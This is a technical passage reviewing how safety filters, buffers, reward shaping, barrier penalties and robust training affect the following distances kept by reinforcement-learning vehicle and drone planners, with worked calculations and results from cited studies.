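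The percentages depend on the errors being normally distributed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues met this problem when they moved from a simulated drone to a real one. Their filter requires a bound on the difference between predicted and actual motion. The largest difference they recorded on the real drone was 0.1267, about six times the bound in their main simulation. Because there were many outliers, they instead used the mean plus three standard deviations, which was 0.0515. About one reading in 740 exceeds such a bound if the errors are normal, but if the distribution is unknown, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that no more than one in ten does.

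A buffer can vary. Hegde and Bouroche's buffer depends on the length of the time step, and Tomashevskiy's filter tightens its threshold in dense traffic.

Engineers can also apply the buffer only in training. Suppose the filter enforces 85 m in training and 79 m on the road. A planner that learned to propose 85 m keeps 6 m of margin on the road and seldom triggers the filter, but one that relied on clipping, like planner B, closes to 79 m. If the filter also enforces 85 m on the road, both planners stay at least 85 m back.

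The best evidence that a buffer changes where a planner settles comes from SECRM-2D. When Shi and colleagues set the final standing distance to 4 m, its cars settled at the predicted gaps. However, SECRM-2D's reward was designed to make it track the limit. In theory, a buffer would also shift a planner rewarded for ordinary progress if that planner would otherwise settle at the limit, but no one has measured this.

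### Rewards that peak at a chosen gap

A reward that peaks at a distance beyond the limit can remove the planner's incentive to close up to it. The resulting margin depends on how far the peak is from the distance at which the filter intervenes, and designers can leave a smaller gap than they might expect.

*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) rewards a car most for a gap of 2 m plus 1.5 s of travel. These values come from a standard car-following model, because the researchers considered their own sample of human driving too small to calibrate them. The reward for a gap S, when the preferred gap is S*, simplifies to

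exp(−½ [ln(S/S*)]²)

so halving the preferred gap costs as much as doubling it. Measured in metres, the reward falls faster on the short side. At 15 m/s the preferred gap is 24.5 m. Driving 10 m closer than that loses 13% of this part of the reward, and driving 10 m further back loses 6%.

Beneath the planner, an override brakes at 4 m/s² whenever the gap falls below

1.5v + (v² − u²)/8

for a follower at speed v and a leader at speed u. When the two speeds are equal, the second term vanishes, and the limit is only 2 m below the preferred gap at any speed. A planner resting exactly at the reward's peak would therefore have 2 m of margin. At 15 m/s, a leader that slowed by little more than half a metre per second would trigger the override. The margin is small because the designers used 1.5 s both for the preferred headway and for the filter's reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.5 s in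 the filter, it would be 17 m at 15 m/s.

The trained cars may have kept somewhat more than this. In one plotted example with the leader at roughly 10 m/s, the car returned to a gap of about 20 m after a disturbance. At that speed, the reward peaks at 17 m and the override's limit is 15 m, so the car had about 5 m of margin over the limit. The human driver in the same situation kept about 40 m.

Across the test recordings from an intersection in Athens, both trained versions followed more closely than the human drivers and stayed near the preferred gap. Their times to collision were similar to the drivers'. This is evidence that a reward can keep a planner near a chosen distance above a filter's limit. The study does not report how many corrections were made, so it is unclear how often the override helped.

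Rewarding a planner for keeping human headways creates a margin only if humans drive further apart than the envelope requires. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) bases part of its reward on a log-normal curve fitted to headways from 1,341 recorded human car-following events. With the published parameters, the curve peaks at 1.26 s. The study measures headway from the front of one car to the front of the next, so at 30 m/s behind a five-metre car the peak corresponds to a gap of about 33 m. RSS requires a larger gap whether it assumes guaranteed braking of 4 or 6 m/s², so this part of the reward would pull the planner towards the limit.

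The trained cars did not settle near the peak. Over 25 simulated drives each, the policy for passengers who ask to go fast averaged a headway of 3.0 s, and the policy for those who ask for comfort averaged 6.4 s. At those averages, the headway term is about 14% and 0.1% of its maximum, respectively.

Slow traffic probably explains much of the difference. The cars averaged about 4.5 m/s on a road with traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing. Time headway grows without limit as speed approaches zero, which is the reason the signalised-intersection study gives for rewarding distance instead. A few seconds of crawling can therefore raise the average headway a great deal even if the car keeps little distance from the one ahead.

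The comfort policy still kept more than twice the fast policy's headway while driving only 2.5% slower. Its reward penalises jerk, which fits the argument that rewarding comfort can make a car follow at a greater distance. But the reward also halves the weights on headway and speed, so the effect of the jerk penalty alone is unknown. Neither policy had a collision. The study describes no safety filter and reports only averages, so it gives no data on filter corrections or on how close either policy came to a safety limit.

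### Barrier-based penalties

Xu and Alrifaee build the penalty from a control barrier function, so that the planner learns to satisfy the condition a filter would otherwise enforce. At each step, they calculate a value ψ from the clearance between two vehicles and how the vehicles' actions will change it over the next tenth of a second. The penalty is zero unless ψ is negative, in which case it grows in proportion to the violation, up to a maximum of 1.

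A penalty of this kind discourages vehicles from approaching too quickly but not from being close. The simulated vehicles had a wheelbase of 16 cm and a top speed of 1 m/s. If two of them stand still 10 cm apart, the barrier penalty is zero because their clearance is not shrinking. The best competing policy trained with a distance penalty had a threshold of 20 cm, and at 10 cm that penalty would be half its maximum. The barrier function measures clearance between circles drawn around the vehicles, so its limit is where the circles touch, with no allowance for stopping distance.

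The barrier reward produced better driving by the researchers' own score, which adds one point for each vehicle that crosses the intersection, subtracts one for each collision, and deducts a small amount for discomfort. Its best policy scored 8.5 over a minute of traffic, compared with 7.7 for the best policy trained with a penalty on time to collision and 4.5 for the best trained with a distance penalty. The barrier reward was also much easier to tune, averaging 7.2 across all the settings tried, compared with −2.3 for the time-to-collision penalty and −2.8 for the distance penalty.

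The barrier-trained policy would have needed only small corrections, which is evidence that it relies less on a filter but not that it keeps larger gaps. A policy trained with the distance penalty might need more correction and still keep larger gaps on average, because its reward favours distance even when nothing is approaching. Designers who want margin from a barrier reward would have to start the penalty while the barrier condition still holds, which amounts to adding a buffer.

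### Incentives to stay inside a cost limit

Most penalty methods for constrained learning act only once the learner exceeds its budget. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add an incentive that starts inside it. Let x be the expected cost minus the limit, so that x is negative when the policy complies. The training loss adds ηC(x), where

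C(x) = x for x ≥ 0, and C(x) = α(e^(x/α) − 1) for x < 0

Below the limit, C keeps falling as the cost falls, so the learner has an incentive to reduce the cost further. This incentive weakens as the cost gets further below the limit, because a constant incentive could make the policy so cautious that it never reaches its goal. With α = 0.5, the incentive is 14% of its strength at the limit when the cost is one unit below it, and 2% when the cost is two units below.

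The policy settles where this incentive balances the reward. If each extra unit of cost brings λ of reward, that happens when λ = ηe^(x/α), which puts the policy α ln(η/λ) inside the limit. With α = 0.5 and η twice as large as λ, this margin is 0.35 units. Most of the experiments used a cost limit of 25, so the margin would be about 1.4% of the limit if the costs were not rescaled in training.

Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that conflicts with this calculation. Under the theorem, their method reaches a solution of the original constrained problem if η is at least as large as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, λ. When the constraint is active, that solution is at the limit. But one step of the proof requires ηC(x) to be at least λx for every negative x, and this fails just inside the limit whenever η is larger than λ. For example, with η = 2, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and x = −0.1, ηC(x) is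 −0.18 and λx is −0.10. The method therefore probably moves the optimum inwards, though only slightly.

In simulated running tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased reward but caused frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 made little difference. The researchers also trained several cars together in the MetaDrive simulator but reported only total reward, which was about the same as for two existing methods. The evidence for this incentive is fewer violations of a budget, and keeping to a budget over a whole drive is weak evidence about the gap at any moment.

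### Training with a filter, and penalising corrections

A filter active during training keeps the learner away from accidents, so the learner may never find out which actions are dangerous. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each junction, a shield calculates the chance of a collision over the next several steps and blocks directions that are too risky.

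The researchers trained agents with no shield, with a plain shield, and with shields that also penalised each blocked action by 100, the same penalty as for losing the game. One penalising shield was strict and blocked even slightly risky moves, while the other blocked only very risky ones. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
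|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Plain shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With shields on, the agents performed about equally well, and the differences are small enough to be mostly chance. With shields removed, the agent that had trained without one did best by a wide margin. The penalties helped the agents trained with shields a little, but those agents still did much worse. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for an action that might cause a collision several steps later is harder to learn from than the collision itself.

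The researchers designed the reward in this experiment to encourage recklessness. An agent earned 100 for winning, even if it won by cutting off the other snake, and only 10 for each apple it ate. All three agents trained with shields concentrated on cutting off their opponent instead of collecting apples at a safe distance. One would expect this if a shield removes the risk of being close. But the researchers did not measure distances between the snakes, and a game that rewards forcing an opponent to crash is a poor model of traffic.

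In a simpler version of the experiment, training with a shield clearly helped as long as the shield stayed on afterwards. With the shield active in play, the agent trained with it won 96 of 100 games, and the agent trained without it won 54.

Penalties worked better in the drone simulations of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. The drone had to follow a figure of eight, and the penalty was proportional to the squared difference between the proposed and permitted commands. The table gives the average return, out of a possible 250, and a measure of how abruptly the commands changed with the filter on.

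| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

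A penalty weight of 10 was enough to remove the dependence on the filter. It also made the flight far smoother, with a return less than 2% below the best. At a weight of 100, the return was about 5% below the best. The comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, because the filtered learners also began every episode from a state the filter had certified as safe.

The task also pushed the drone toward the boundary, because its permitted area was 5% smaller than the path it was told to follow. The closest permitted path therefore runs along the boundary at the ends of the figure. A heavy penalty trains the drone to stop proposing commands beyond the boundary, but a command exactly at the boundary incurs no penalty. The results show fewer and smaller corrections, but the study doesn't report distances from the boundary.

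A penalty on corrections could still produce some margin if the planner's proposals or measurements are noisy. Many learning algorithms add random variation to each action to explore alternatives. A planner whose average proposal is exactly the highest permitted acceleration exceeds it half the time and is penalized whenever it does. It can avoid most penalties by keeping far enough back that the permitted acceleration is higher than anything it is likely to propose.

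The cruise-control filter described earlier permits a follower at its leader's speed to accelerate at up to κh/τ, where h is the margin. With κ = 0.5 per second and τ = 1.8 s, each 1.8 m of margin raises the permitted acceleration by 0.5 m/s². If the random variation in acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², a planner needs 3.6 m of margin to stay two standard deviations below the limit. Whether keeping that much margin increases the planner's total reward depends on the size of the penalty and the reward for following closely.

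This mechanism may partly explain the result of Kamran and colleagues. Their junction planner lost reward for every rejected choice and needed much less intervention than a policy that always used the limit. They measured how severe the interventions were, so the size of any extra margin is conjecture.

### What optimality under a filter guarantees

The 2025 theorem by Oh and colleagues, described earlier, shows that training under a filter need not make the planner worse if the filter is ideal.

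Such a filter leaves any policy that is already safe unchanged, so that policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The best policy in the filtered environment therefore earns at least as much as the best safe policy. It cannot earn more, because the filter makes the car behave safely whatever the planner proposes, so the two rewards are equal.

The equality is between rewards and does not determine the following distance. If the best safe behaviour in the toy case is to follow at 79 m, the best filtered planner also follows at 79 m. Adding a penalty for corrections does not change this, because a planner that proposes exactly 79 m is never corrected. A designer can therefore have a filter that does not reduce performance and a planner that never needs correcting, but still have a margin of zero.

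Real filters often block some safe actions, which can reduce performance. Brosowsky's acceleration cap keeps a car about 48 m behind a steady leader at 30 m/s, although the RSS distance under his parameters is 30 m. A planner whose reward would peak at 35 m loses reward under that cap but gains 13 m of margin. A conservative filter can therefore add margin that the theorem's ideal filter would not.

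The drone results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it closely. Drones trained and run without a filter earned returns of up to 229, more than any filtered drone, but they broke the constraints. Adding a filter after training lowered the return of every one of these drones. With the filter on, the best drone trained under it earned 214.1 and the best drone trained without it earned 210.3, a difference well within the variation between runs.

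### Training against a range of dynamics

Every method so far takes the brakes, delays and sensors of the training simulator as given. Robust constrained learning replaces the single simulator with a set U of possible ones. The learner looks for a policy π that solves

maximise min R(π, P) subject to max C(π, P) ≤ budget

where R is expected reward, C is expected cost, and the minimum and maximum are taken over every model P in U. The policy has to stay within its budget under the worst model in the set, not only under the most likely one.

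Requiring the distance to be safe for every following car in a set U has the effect of a buffer that the learner computes. If U contains cars that brake at anything from 3.5 to 4 m/s², the minimum safe distance for all of them is 96 m, rather than the 79 m given by the original formula. A planner rewarded for closeness would then settle at about 96 m, with 17 m of margin by the original formula but none for the weakest brakes in the set. Solutions to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's robust linear programs can likewise lie at the edge of the stricter constraints.

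A simpler and more common method, domain randomisation, draws a different model for each training episode and maximises the average result, which can give little weight to rare combinations of conditions. Suppose each drive lasts ten minutes, the brakes are weak in 5% of drives, and the leader makes the worst-case emergency stop in 1%. The two coincide once in 2,000 drives. In the toy case with k = 25, following at 96 m instead of 79 m reduces the reward by about 68 units per drive, so the crash penalty would have to exceed about 137,000 for the longer gap to give a higher average reward. If training instead uses weak brakes in every drive, the required penalty falls to about 6,800, which is still large because emergency stops remain rare.

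Training must also include crashes that the filter fails to prevent because its braking value is wrong. The simulator therefore has to vary the car's brakes while the filter keeps using 4 m/s². If the filter uses each simulated car's true braking instead, it prevents the crash every time, and the planner doesn't learn to allow for a wrong value.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues randomised the simulated dynamics and added noise when they trained controllers for a drone. In real flight, the filtered learners scored 305.5 to 316.1 out of a possible 375, a learner trained with only a penalty for violations scored 311.7, and one trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 263.5. All of them trained with the same variation, so the experiment does not show how the variation affected the score or the distance from the boundary.

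In the signalised-intersection study, the car coped with a test outside its training conditions. It had trained partly behind simulated leaders whose speed varied randomly. In the test, a leader braked at 6 m/s², harder than the car's own maximum of 4 m/s², and the car stopped about 2 m behind it. Judging from the speeds described, the leader was travelling at about 12.5 m/s. At that speed the reward's preferred gap is 20.75 m, which would let the car start braking 1.1 s after the leader and still avoid a collision. The preferred gap alone could therefore explain the result, whether or not the varied training helped.

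Choosing U raises the same difficulty as choosing parameters for RSS. If U includes a follower on ice behind a leader on a clear track, the minimum distance at 30 m/s rises to 125 m. A planner that cannot tell ice from dry road would have to keep that distance everywhere, and a full lane would carry 35% fewer cars than it does at 79 m.
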